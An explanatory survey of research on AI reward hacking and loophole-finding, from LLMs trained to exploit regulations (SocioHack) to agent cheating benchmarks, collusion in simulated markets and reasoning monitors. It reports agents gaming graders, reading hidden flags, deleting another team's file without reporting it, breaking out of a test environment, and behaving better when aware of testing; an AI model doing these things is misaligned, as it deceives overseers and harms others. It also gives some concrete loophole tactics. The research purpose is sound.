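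The learner writes six plans per round. A plan that breaks a patch gets no reward. Any other valid plan gets 1 if it beats the best score so far and 0.5 otherwise, plus up to 1 more for its rank within the round. In an invented example, the best earlier score is 100, one plan breaks a patch, and the other five score 60, 70, 80, 90 and 140. If the ranks run evenly from 0 to 1, those five plans receive 0.5, 0.75, 1, 1.25 and 2. The average reward over all six is about 0.92. Training makes the plans with above-average rewards more likely, especially the one that scored 140.

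After each round, Gemini writes a patch for every exploit that succeeded, and the learner reads the longer rulebook in the next round. A standard run lasts ten rounds, or sixty plans. The reward therefore gives the learner an incentive to find a new way to score after each fix, roughly like the one JP Morgan's traders had as California kept changing its rules.

To measure success, Gemini compares the plans with the historical patches that Liu and colleagues had removed. A patch counts as rediscovered if at least one plan exploits the loophole it closed.

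### What the learners found

Liu and colleagues compared training with three other methods that were also limited to sixty plans. The first drew all sixty from the original model at once. The second prompted the original model repeatedly, each time showing it the growing list of patches. The third was an evolutionary search, in which a language model combined and altered the best plans so far. The table gives the share of removed or planted loopholes that each method found.

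| Method | Real regulations | Invented rules, realistic setting | Invented rules, fantasy setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 61% | 52% | 52% |
| Sixty plans at once | 54% | 44% | 61% |
| Evolutionary search | 53% | 52% | 59% |
| Repeated prompting with patches | 43% | 46% | 51% |

On the real regulations, training uncovered the most loopholes. It also had the highest share of plans that matched a historical patch, at 91 percent, compared with 84 percent for generating sixty plans at once. But its lead was small. Each regulation had about ten removed patches, and training found less than one more of them per regulation than simple sampling did. The model could already find most of these loopholes before training.

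Four other open models rediscovered 46 to 52 percent of the historical patches after the same training. Liu and colleagues do not report those models' rates without the training, so the result shows that the behaviour is common but not how much of it the training caused.

In one rediscovery, an airline plan recommended hidden-city ticketing, in which a traveller buys a cheap ticket to a more distant city and gets off at the connection. Under the plan, the traveller takes only carry-on luggage, because checked bags go on to the final stop, and doesn't link a frequent-flyer account, which the airline could suspend. This plan alone matched nine of the ten historical patches. In a separate run ten times as long, all the learner's airline plans together matched only seven, so results for a single regulation can vary a good deal from run to run.

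For American drug patents, the learner's early exploits appeared in the order that real reforms addressed them. The first used repeated 30-month delays to keep generic drugs off the market, a practice Congress stopped in 2003. The next paid generic manufacturers to stay out of the market, which the Supreme Court opened to antitrust challenge in 2013. Later exploits used practices that Congress has debated but not yet banned. Liu and colleagues describe this ordering as a tendency rather than a guarantee.

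Liu and colleagues multiplied the points lost for bad outcomes, such as a suspended account, by up to 20. This delayed the first successful exploit but hardly changed the share of patches rediscovered. One likely reason is that a good exploit avoids the event that triggers the penalty, so the size of the penalty makes no difference. Changes to the training procedure, such as making the learner's plans less varied, also slowed discovery without stopping it.

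The model's own safeguards also caught little. It often refused when the researchers bluntly asked it to hack a system, but almost never when they asked it to score well under the same rules. It also refused far more often when an invented rule system sounded like a real institution than when the same rules governed a magical academy or an alliance of planets. When asked to review its own exploits, it flagged 37 percent of them on average.

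Liu and colleagues extended training to 100 rounds on five of the real regulations. Scores mostly peaked early, but the number of separate loopholes kept growing, reaching 64 for drug patents and 65 for airline tickets. In the drug-patent and credit-card cases, later plans used the patches' wording but relied on the same mechanism as before. Many patches had described the visible form of an exploit. Similarly, the FCC's bid menus stopped bidders from putting coded digits in their bids but did not stop retaliation.

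The patches had some effect. By the last round, no plans passed under four of the five regulations, and 17 percent passed under the fifth. A long list of narrow patches may eventually block most attempts, though Liu and colleagues do not report how many legitimate plans it would also block.

### Memory, search and the judge

The model may have reproduced famous loopholes from its training text instead of working them out. That text presumably included travel forums, legal commentary and news reports about the abuses that the patches stopped. The airline plan includes advice to book in a browser's incognito mode, which sounds like a tip from a forum. Memorization could also explain why the drug-patent exploits appeared in historical order.

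Liu and colleagues used invented rule systems to test whether a model was only recalling known scandals when it found loopholes. They took ten general types of loophole from earlier research, such as manipulating a count or staying just below a threshold. They had a language model build 20 realistic settings around these types, then rewrite each setting as fantasy with the same underlying rules. The model being trained found about half of the planted loopholes, so it was doing more than recalling particular scandals. It may still have recognised the types, which are well known.

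Transfer between rule sets is a stronger argument that memory alone doesn't explain the results. A model trained only on the real regulations did better on both invented sets than models trained directly on those sets, by more than 15 percentage points. This suggests that training taught a general habit of looking for gaps. However, the figure comes from the best of several saved stages of training, and choosing the best stage afterwards inflates the result.

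The invented systems raise a different problem for the paper's main claim that updating the model finds loopholes other kinds of search miss. In these systems, sixty plans from the original model found 61 percent of the loopholes, while training found 52 percent. Evolutionary search also beat training there, and matched it in the realistic settings. Liu and colleagues explain that each invented system contains one concentrated weakness, so little is left to discover after the first success. That could explain why training had a smaller lead, but not why it fell behind. Perhaps training narrows the range of plans too soon when there are only six per round. The evidence supports a more general conclusion, that a capable model aiming at a score finds loopholes without being told to, whether through training or many attempts.

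The results also depend heavily on Gemini, which simulates the consequences, writes the patches and matches plans to patches. Liu and colleagues checked its matching against human labels on 100 pairs of plans and patches. Two annotators agreed on 83 pairs, and a third settled the rest. Gemini's answers agreed with the final labels on 93. It sometimes wrongly counted a plan as a match when the plan did what the patch required, such as removing pre-ticked consent boxes, and sometimes missed an exploit that the patch would have blocked only indirectly.

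Annotators also checked how Gemini translated 64 plans into actions, and 90 percent of their individual judgements accepted the translation. Where Gemini had recorded at least one action, both annotators accepted the translation for 74 percent of plans. These checks do not establish that the simulated consequences would occur in a real market or court.

Training could also have taught the learner to exploit the simulator's scoring, which would itself be reward hacking. To test this, Liu and colleagues showed the learner pairs of plans and asked which one the simulator would score higher. It was right 54 percent of the time, barely better than chance, and they take this as evidence that it had not learned what the simulator scores highly. The test is weak because a learner can adapt to a scorer without being able to predict its scores, just as the agent playing CoastRunners exploited the game's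 scoring without being able to explain it.

The claim that the learner discovered new loopholes also calls for caution. On the real regulations, 13 percent of its distinct plans matched no historical patch, and Liu and colleagues count these as novel. But an unmatched plan could just as well be unworkable. They accept that such plans need a feasibility check and that a human expert must review any proposed loophole. They also say that their simulations provide evidence of a mechanism but do not measure real economic damage, and that they did not test the leading companies' closed models or agents that use tools.

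In similar work on tax law, Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme's *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?* (2025) tested language models on checking American tax-avoidance strategies, filling gaps in incomplete ones and inventing new ones. One model produced a strategy that appeared to be new. *Can AI expose tax loopholes?* (2025) describes a different approach, which turns the law into formal rules and searches them by simulation. This approach exposed loopholes in one advanced case study, but even larger language models translated legal text into formal rules too poorly for wide use. SocioHack avoids that translation by letting a language model interpret the plans, but this requires trusting the model's interpretation.

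### Honest bidding and honest rankings

SocioHack's learner acts alone, but many payment rules depend on how several participants respond to one another. Experiments can show whether a strategy-proof rule works as intended when the bidders are language models instead of people.

In *Engineering Simplicity*, Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026) had groups of three models bid for an item worth between $0 and $49 to each. In a second-price sealed-bid auction, where bidding one's true value is always best, the four models tested bid too low by averages of $0.50 to $5.30. Many explained that they were bidding just below their value to keep a profit margin, which makes sense only in a first-price auction. An ascending auction, which is obviously strategy-proof in Li's sense, reduced the average shortfall to between $0.10 and $1.20. Obviously strategy-proof rules therefore help weaker language models as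 they help people. More capable models already bid close to their true values, so the format makes less difference to them.

A short explanation also helped. When Zhu and colleagues told the models that a bid determines whether they win and not what they pay, the average error fell from $3.20 to $1.95, although none of the 600 plans the models then wrote repeated this point. Asking the models to consider the worst case raised the share of plans that discussed it from 2 percent to 43 percent, but did not detectably improve the bids. A model's stated reasoning was therefore a poor guide to which changes had improved its bids.

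Matching rules assign people to places without using prices. In deferred acceptance, students rank schools, and each school provisionally holds its highest-priority applicants while rejected students apply to their next choice. Students cannot gain by misreporting their preferences, but in experiments many misreport them anyway. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026) found that language models ranked their options truthfully much more often than people did under comparable rules. Centralised matching also generally gave more stable and efficient results than letting the models negotiate freely.

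However, the models' honesty did not always follow the incentives. They were also highly truthful under a modified version of deferred acceptance that is not strategy-proof, and the strategy-proof rule top trading cycles did not always make them more truthful. They may have been answering the question as asked instead of working out which answer would benefit them most. This is a drawback for a designer who wants to expose a bad rule, because a model that tells the truth out of habit will make a manipulable rule look safe.

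### High prices without a cartel

*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) tested whether sellers who can talk will fix prices. Five language-model buyers and five language-model sellers traded in a market where both sides could post offers over 30 rounds. Each unit was worth $80 to a seller and $100 to a buyer, and the competitive price was $90. In some sessions the sellers could message one another. In others, the researchers also told them that an overseer was reading the messages, or that their chief executive was tracking the average price of their trades and would decommission them if margins were poor.

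| Sellers' situation | Average trade price | Sellers' total profit |
|---|---|---|
| No messages | $87.71 | $613 |
| Messages | $90.52 | $451 |
| Messages and an overseer | $86.24 | $365 |
| Messages and pressure from the chief executive | $96.26 | $378 |
| Messages, an overseer and pressure | $96.16 | $450 |

Messages led sellers to coordinate more and ask for higher prices. Oversight reduced this, but pressure from the chief executive overrode it. The profits do not look like those of a successful cartel, though the margins of error are wide. One explanation for the low profit under pressure is that the executive's message made average price a proxy for profit. A seller can keep that average high by refusing to trade, which earns nothing.

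Prices above the competitive level are also weak evidence of collusion among language models. In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026) repeated a 1962 experiment by the economist Vernon Smith in which human traders quickly settled near the competitive price. Newer models settled there slowly or not at all, even though they had no way to message one another. By the fifth round, traders using Gemini 3.1 Pro were paying an average of $2.24, against a competitive price of $2.00. Those using GPT-5.4 improved their offers one cent at a time and completed only two to four of the six trades that theory predicted. Repeated one-cent cuts, which researchers have read as a signal between colluding sellers, may just be how these models haggle.

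Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, studied what reinforcement learning had taught a small language model that set prices against one competitor. A cartel needs some way to punish a member that cuts its price, so they tested for punishment directly. They copied a running market, forced one seller in the copy to cut its price by 10 percent, and compared the other seller's response with what it did in the original.

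| Training partner | What the model learned | Profit against its own copy, competitive level = 1 | Response when the copy cuts its price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own copy | A fixed markup | Near 1 | None |
| A seller that repeats the model's last price | To keep its price high | 1.50 | None |
| A seller that often undercuts | To match each cut | 1.49 | Matches the cut in full |

The second and third models earned almost the same high profit, but only the third punished a price cut. Its punishment made a 10 percent cut unprofitable in only four of nine training runs, and smaller cuts were still profitable. The second model had learned to avoid price cuts that might be punished, but not to punish them itself. A regulator would need different remedies for the two models but could not use price records to tell them apart.

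The best response to the undercutting seller was a costly price war that would have made it stop, but none of these models learned to do this. In each run, the model started a price war only 5 to 23 times in roughly 40,000 chances, too few for training to reinforce. When Tran and Yu replaced one response in ten with a price war and trained the model on the result, it learned the strategy every time, though mostly only for situations like the ones where they had forced it. Simpler learning programs that try every price found the strategy in 49 of 50 runs, with about 30 times as much experience.

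A language model may not always search more widely than a firm. It starts with strong tendencies to try some strategies over others, and training mostly strengthens some of those tendencies. It may therefore miss exploits that no sensible trader would attempt, as well as some that a trader would think of but the model rarely tries.

### Reputation and published rules

Online marketplaces rely on ratings to keep sellers honest. Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) simulated such a marketplace in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*. The buyers and sellers were all copies of GPT-4o, and the platform set all prices. A seller earned $4 on an honestly described high-quality item, $1 on an honestly described low-quality item and $6 on a low-quality item sold as high-quality. Buyers discovered the quality only after paying, and their ratings appeared after a delay.

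Before the sellers acted, the researchers asked about their plans. Every seller planned to exploit the end of the market, when a bad rating could no longer hurt it. In 63 percent of cases sellers intended to re-enter under a new identity, and in 43 percent they intended to take advantage of the early rounds before ratings appeared. Their behavior was milder than their plans. With ratings alone, about 13 percent of sales involved a misrepresented item. The questions may have prompted some of the plans. Tran and Yu found a similar gap in pricing, where several models wrote about price wars that they never started.

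Lei and colleagues then let sellers back a claim of high quality with an $8 deposit, which the seller lost if a buyer challenged the claim and proved it false. A seller who made $6 by cheating would lose $2 overall if caught. An honest sale of the same item earned $4, so honesty is more profitable if buyers challenge more than a quarter of false claims (6 − 8 × 0.25 = 4). The share of misrepresented sales fell to about 3 percent, and both buyers and sellers did better. Unlike the small deposits in Britain's 3G auction, this one exceeded the gain from breaking the promise.

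Further tests added messages among the sellers about rising fees, a price war or financial distress. The deposit nearly eliminated cheating under two of these pressures but made little difference in the price war. Even without the deposit, sellers misrepresented only 7 to 10 sales per run in these tests, compared with 46 without the messages. The messages should have encouraged fraud, and it is unclear from the experiment why there was less of it. The experiment used one model and only five runs per condition, so the direction of the deposit's effect is more credible than its size.

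The argument for keeping the weights of a scoring rule secret is that publishing them could make the rule easier to exploit. *When Disclosure Is Compulsory* (Wang and Fielbaum, 2026) examined this for ride-hailing, because a European Union directive requires platforms to explain their automated decisions to drivers. The study simulated 500 drivers in Manhattan, each a language model trying to maximise its own income, under two methods of sending idle drivers to other areas. Drivers that could read the rules declined about 25 percent of the platform's offers, compared with 80 percent for drivers that could not.

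Disclosing its policy cost the platform 3.7 percent of its profit if the policy sent drivers to places where it had just lost passengers, and nothing if the policy used a forecast of demand. When only some drivers used a language model, under the first policy they took fares from drivers who followed the platform's instructions. Under the second, they mostly picked up passengers who would otherwise have gone unserved. The effect of disclosure therefore depended on the policy, and a designer could find out which policy was safer before publishing either.

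### Models as red-team bidders

A designer might use models to predict how people will behave under a draft rule or to find the most profitable way to abuse it, and these jobs call for different models. *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (Shah, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared five models with people in seven kinds of auction. Three large models without extended reasoning, including GPT-4o, had trouble with broadly the same formats as people. Like people's bids, theirs were further from the theoretical bid in first-price auctions than in second-price ones, and they also did better when the price rose openly.

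The models' mistakes differed in size from people's, and often in direction. People tend to bid too high in second-price auctions, while two of those three models mostly bid too low. GPT-5-mini, which reasons at length before answering, bid almost exactly as theory prescribes in the sealed-bid auctions with private values. That makes it a worse stand-in for people, but possibly a better one for a firm with expert advisers. Shah and colleagues recommend using groups of models to compare designs, not to forecast how far bids will be off. Running more than 1,000 auctions cost them less than $400.

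SocioHack is the more relevant experiment for finding abuses. Liu and colleagues suggest that regulators could run draft laws through similar training, and the results support trying this. In sixty attempts, a fairly small model recovered about half of the loopholes that institutions had discovered only after people used them. A regulator would not need to trust the model's judgement, because each proposed exploit is a specific claim that a lawyer or engineer can check.

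As with laboratory tests, finding no exploit would be much less informative than finding one, partly because of how SocioHack computes its scores. The learner can write any plan, but only actions on the simulator's list have any effect. Someone who already knew the historical loopholes could list the actions those loopholes required, but nobody can do this for a new rule whose loopholes are unknown. An exploit that depended on an unlisted action would therefore earn nothing, and training would discourage it.

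Real firms use moves that a designer might leave out of a simulation, such as the partnerships and legal threats in Europe's 3G auctions. They also have more information about their own costs and equipment than a model given only the regulation. But a learner in simulation can fail without consequences, so it may find abuses that a firm would consider too risky.

A designer can widen the search by both collecting many plans from an untrained model and doing a separate training run, since neither method was consistently better in SocioHack. The designer should also reward models directly for profit, because if they are only asked to take part, they may answer honestly out of habit. Tran and Yu's forced price wars suggest that the designer could insert moves a model rarely tries into training and see whether they are profitable, though this works only for abuses the designer already suspects.

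## Tests of the same design practices on reward functions

A developer can train copies of one learner under two rewards and compare the results, which no government could do with its licence sales. Experiments on reward functions can therefore test simulation, red-teaming and simplicity more directly than auction records can.

### How often current models cheat

The AI security company Gray Swan runs the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often 20 models cheat when they work as agents on ordinary tasks. The test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of build files. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

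Some of the rates below come from *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), an InternetUA news report on the tracker.

| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
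| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The wide range suggests that developers can do a lot to reduce cheating, though it isn't clear from the scores which practices reduced it. Serious incidents can still happen when cheating is rare. InternetUA reports that in July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test.

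How often a model cheats depends heavily on the test. Gray Swan gives Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 the same score, but peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, found that Fable 5.2 cheated about 10 percent of the time and Opus 5.5 about 30 percent on a benchmark whose tasks contain deliberate opportunities to cheat. Rates are higher still when a task has no honest solution. The web page *Reward Hacking* summarises results on impossible coding problems. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released to selected organisations in April 2026, cheated 37.5 percent of the time, and 20 percent when the prompt told it not to. The older Opus 4.6 cheated 45 percent of the time without that instruction and 37.5 percent with it.

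Models may also cheat less because they notice that someone is testing them. In one of peralice's environments, Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 percent of runs, and in 7 percent after peralice added a line saying the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57 to 53 percent. These results come from a few days' work on a single environment, and peralice calls them very tentative.

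Anthropic's own figures give some support to the concern. cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic examined the internal workings of Claude Mythos 5.2 during its behavioural audits. In 43 percent of the transcripts, an AI judge concluded that awareness of being tested had shaped a substantive choice. Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether that awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

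Reports from ordinary use avoid the problem of test awareness, but they don't show how often reward hacking occurs. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 public complaints about AI agents. An automated classifier labelled 217 of them as reward hacking. Nobody has verified the complaints, and the total number of tasks that agents performed is unknown.

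### Optimising against a reward on a small scale

Before a full training run, a developer can test a reward function by generating many answers from an existing model, picking the one the reward scores highest, and checking whether it is good. This method, called best-of-n sampling, is the nearest equivalent to trying an auction rule on volunteers. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* to measure what happens when a learner optimizes an imperfect reward too far.

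Having people judge every answer would have been too expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a large reward model, which they called the gold model, instead. They trained smaller proxy reward models on the gold model's labels, then optimised a language model against a proxy using either best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first, levelled off and then fell, a pattern called over-optimisation.

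The gold score followed a simple curve. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the distribution of answers has moved from the original model's. The curves were approximately:

- best-of-n sampling: gold score = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β ln d)

α describes how much the proxy helps at first and β how quickly its errors take over. Each method has its own values of both. With best-of-n sampling, the gold score peaks at d = α/2β.

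For best-of-n, the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, so the number of samples determines how far the answers have moved. Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.2, which are invented values.

| Samples per question | Distance d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 1.16 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.58 | 1.02 |

A developer who stopped at 100 samples would see a reward that worked well. To see the fall after 1,400 samples, the developer would have to optimise harder and measure the results with something better than the proxy.

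Larger proxy models and more training data for them reduced over-optimisation. A penalty for moving away from the original model didn't raise the learner's gold score at a given distance, so it worked much like stopping early. A larger language model gained less from optimisation than a smaller one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance. That is encouraging for small trials, though the study compared only two model sizes, both tiny by current standards.

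Stronger learners sometimes find exploits that weaker ones never try. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt trained learners of different sizes to control some of the cars on a simulated motorway. The designer wanted short journeys, but the reward measured average speed. Smaller learners eased the flow of merging traffic, while larger ones stopped cars on the slip road from joining, which kept the motorway fast and left those cars waiting. A designer who tested the reward only with a small learner would not have seen this exploit.

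More recent work suggests that trials can mislead even when they use the learner the developer intends to train. In *RHYVE*, Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied how to choose among candidate rewards, some written by language models. They paused training, copied the learner, trained each copy briefly under a different reward, and compared the copies on one common measure of success. Because the copies started from the same point, differences in their earlier experience could not explain the results.

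The main task was a simulated robot-arm problem in which success is rare early on. While the learner was still weak, the ranking of rewards was unstable or favoured one that gave credit for rough progress. Once the learner had improved, a reward closer to the actual task consistently ranked first. Longer trials revealed this earlier but took more computation. Tests of Britain's 3G auction design were similarly misleading until the team raised the volunteers' pay, although the volunteers had lacked effort, while the learner lacked skill.

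Wu and colleagues then used the two rewards in sequence, starting with the progress reward. Across eight runs, training on the task reward alone reached an average peak success score of 0.215 but finished at 0.022. A short warm-up on the progress reward raised the peak to 0.389 and the final score to 0.163, while a warm-up twice as long gave a peak of 0.233. Results varied a lot between runs, and they do not recommend one schedule for every task. With one set of rewards written by language models, a schedule chosen on separate runs reached a peak of 0.800, compared with 0.211 for training on the task reward from the start. With another set, the peaks were 0.298 and 0.145.

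These short trials compare how well rewards teach a task, but do not search for ways to exploit the rewards. They also need a trustworthy measure of success, as does Carroll's guarantee for linear contracts. A direct test of whether small trials give warning of exploits would list those a small learner found, train a much stronger learner on the same reward, and count the new exploits. None of these experiments did that with a current frontier model.

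Best-of-n sampling has a related limitation, because it can select only answers that the original model already produces. An exploit that appears once in 10,000 answers will probably appear several times in 60,000 samples, but one that requires a long sequence of unusual steps may never appear. Sampling is still worth doing, as the results from SocioHack's untrained model suggest.

### Capping and reshaping the reward

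If the damage comes from pursuing a reward too far, a developer can limit the reward's influence. Wang and colleagues, who used an example of slanted political answers to show that the best reward may exaggerate a user's preferences, also derived the best reward under a fixed cap. It gives the full cap to answers above a certain quality and nothing to those below it.

As an invented example, suppose a model gives a poor answer 60 percent of the time, a decent one 30 percent and an excellent one 10 percent. These are worth 0, 5 and 10 to the user. The reward is capped at 2. Each answer's probability is multiplied by e^r, where r is its reward, and the probabilities are then rescaled to total 100 percent.

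| Rewards for poor, decent and excellent answers | Resulting shares | Average value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 and 0 | 60%, 30% and 10% | 2.50 |
| 0, 1 and 2 | 28%, 38% and 34% | 5.32 |
| 0, 2 and 2 | 17%, 62% and 21% | 5.20 |
| 0, 0 and 2 | 37%, 18% and 45% | 5.42 |

Wang and colleagues prove that the best cut-off equals the average value of the trained model's answers. Here that average is 5.42, so a decent answer worth 5 earns no reward. The model produces poor answers more often than it would under proportional rewards, but it also produces enough excellent ones to compensate. To find the cut-off for a real question, a developer can sample answers from the original model and adjust the cut-off until it matches the predicted average.

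The cap also limits exploitation. With a cap of 2, no answer can become more than e², or about 7.4, times as common as it was. A worthless answer that fools the reward model and originally appeared 1 percent of the time can reach at most 7.4 percent. Wang and colleagues report that capping reduced reward hacking in their own tests. GPT-4 judged that answers from models trained on the reshaped reward won or tied more than 66 percent of the time on average against each of the alternatives.

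However, the theorem assumes that the reward model's scores match the user's true preferences. If the reward model overrates an answer enough to lift it past the cut-off, that answer gets the same reward as the best possible one. The experiments also applied the reward while a finished model was generating answers and did not train a model on it. They therefore don't show whether a two-level reward would withstand a long training run, in which a model can move much further from where it started.

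### Searching tasks and graders for exploits

Red-teaming a training task means looking for ways to pass its grader without doing the work. Much of the published evidence comes from benchmarks, which test finished models, but many benchmarks use the same kinds of grader as training.

Simple probes can expose flaws in a reward function. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) describes an airline customer-service test called τ-bench, which checks whether the agent leaves the booking database in the correct state. Some customers request things the airline's rules forbid, so the correct state for those tasks is an unchanged database. An agent that did nothing passed 38 percent of the airline tasks.

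Language models can also strengthen a grader. In *UTBoost* (2025), Yu, Zhu and colleagues used a language model to write extra tests for SWE-bench, a collection of real software bugs that uses automatic tests to grade each proposed fix. The extra tests revealed 36 tasks with inadequate tests and 345 wrong fixes that the original grader had accepted.

Software developers had already reviewed and approved some of those tasks for a 500-task version called SWE-bench Verified, yet UTBoost's corrections affected 24 percent of the entries on that version's leaderboard. The reviewers had mainly looked for vague instructions and for tests that would reject a correct fix, and hardly any had looked for tests that would accept a wrong one. California's make-whole formula passed its audit for a similar reason.

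Reading what agents did is slower but finds much more. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions and audited each of the 1,518 runs. In these tasks, an agent proves it has broken into a system by finding a hidden piece of text called a flag. With no instruction against cheating, 37.1 percent of passes involved it. Agents looked up published solutions or read the flag from the testing system's files. The average pass rate was 41.5 percent, but only 26.1 percent of attempts were honest solutions.

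Earlier audits of Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, had reported far less cheating. One found it in 0.3 percent of all logs and another in 3.4 percent of successful runs. The audits covered different models and did not all count the same thing, so some of the gap may reflect a real change in how often models cheat. Still, a developer who relied on those numbers would have had little reason to inspect the graders.

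A careful reader can also dismiss a real exploit. When peralice's automatic grader flagged some of Fable 5.2's solutions, peralice skimmed them, found the model's explanations convincing and suspected a bug in the grader. A closer look showed that the numbers the model said it had used differed slightly from the ones in its code, and the difference mattered. If peralice had trusted the explanations and changed the grader to fit them, the change would have weakened a grader that was working.

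*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants exploits in a set of command-line tasks. Each exploit leaves a trace that a program can recognise, so the program can count cheating without relying on readers or interpreting the agent's intentions. Such a test can compare models and remedies reliably, but it measures only whether an agent takes the planted exploits and does not find any that the designer overlooked.

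There is less evidence on whether repaired tasks stay repaired. Kouremetis tried repairing the instructions, but telling models to solve the tasks legitimately did not stop the cheating. A stricter version, which listed forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, cut cheating from 33 to 8.5 percent. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and agents moved from searching the web to probing the testing system. Four models cheated more under the stricter instructions, but some of those increases may be chance. Each model had only 23 runs under each set of instructions, so one extra case changes its rate by more than four percentage points.

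Unlike a learner in training, these agents were not learning from their failures during the test. SocioHack provides closer evidence. Its learner kept training and got around some of the patches. A direct test for ordinary coding tasks would be to repair a set of graders, train a fresh and more capable learner on them, and count the exploits that returned in a new form.

### Checkable answers, learned judges and rubrics

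A simple reward checks one thing that a program can verify, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct. Many tasks have no such check, so developers use a learned reward model or have a language model score outputs against a rubric, which is a list of criteria. These rewards cover more of what the designer wants, so the learner should shift less effort toward whatever is easy to measure. But they depend on a judge the learner may be able to fool.

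DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, partly compared the two approaches while training its reasoning model. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains that the company used fixed rules to reward correct answers in mathematics and coding, and avoided learned reward models there because models tend to exploit them during large-scale training. It had no fixed rule for general helpfulness, so it used a learned reward, but only in the last 400 of 1,700 training steps. In a longer run with the helpfulness reward, the reward score kept rising while the model's performance on programming problems fell.

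A learned judge can fail even when it is given the correct answer. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked language models to decide whether a response matched a reference answer. The judges often approved responses that contained only a colon or an opening phrase about solving the problem step by step. The researchers discovered the flaw when a learner in training began writing little more than such openings. They then trained a new judge with about 20,000 additional examples of empty openings marked as wrong, and it almost never accepted them. The added examples targeted a known exploit, so their success does not show that the new judge had no others.

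Rubrics have the same weakness across more criteria. In *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (2025), Huang and colleagues built a system with more than 10,000 of them. Early in training, the learner began opening its answers by praising the user's question and closing them by praising its own work, and the judge rewarded both. Huang and colleagues wrote another rubric to penalise this behaviour and applied it in later training.

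Checkable rewards are harder to earn through flattery, but a learner can still exploit the check. A mathematical answer is difficult to fake because comparing it with the reference answer usually shows whether it is correct. A coding reward is easier to exploit because it checks a program's outputs on only a few tests, and the learner may write code that handles only those cases. The learner also often works on the same computer as the tests, so it may be able to alter them. In peralice's control task, which came from a public benchmark and had known flaws, Fable 5.2 tuned its solution to the test data and did much of the work outside the part of the program that the grader measured.

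| Reward | What it can cover | Typical exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Reference answer checked by a program | Questions with one correct answer | Guessing, or reaching the answer by wrong reasoning |
| Automatic software tests | Behaviour that the tests exercise | Special-casing the tests or interfering with them |
| Learned reward model or AI judge | Qualities that people can recognise | Flattery, confident style and empty formulas |
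| Long rubric scored by an AI judge | Many stated qualities | Appearing to meet each criterion |

Developers cannot rank these rewards from reports of single training runs, because the learners, tasks and amounts of training all differ. The reports also come from researchers who noticed something odd, as economists did with auctions. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 such accounts, including one of an agent that sought out drug-induced hallucinations inside a video game to fake success. The collection shows how varied exploits are, but a developer could not use it to estimate the risk of a particular reward. Estimating that risk would require training the same learner on the same tasks separately with a checkable reward, a reward model and a rubric, then having independent experts judge the results.

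The available evidence favours a checkable reward when the check covers nearly everything the designer wants and the learner cannot tamper with it. A reward function is not harder to game just because it is short. Adding criteria is worthwhile if the judge can assess them reliably, but if the judge scores a criterion by appearance, the learner can score well by imitating that appearance.

### Penalties and monitors

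Developers can also penalise exploits they catch. In SocioHack, larger penalties for bad outcomes delayed the first exploit but hardly changed how many the learner eventually found. Penalties depend on detection, and the most informative experiment on detection used models that write out their reasoning before they act.

Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, studied a model that had learned to exploit flaws in coding tasks. They used a weaker language model to monitor its work for cheating. In one test, the monitor caught about 95 percent of cases when it could read the model's reasoning and about 60 percent when it could see only the actions. The model's reasoning often included explicit plans to get round the tests.

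Market monitors rarely get evidence as revealing as the AI model's reasoning. JP Morgan, for example, gave California's grid operator incomplete answers. The model's reasoning was probably more revealing because training had rewarded only its final results, which gave it no incentive to make the reasoning look innocent.

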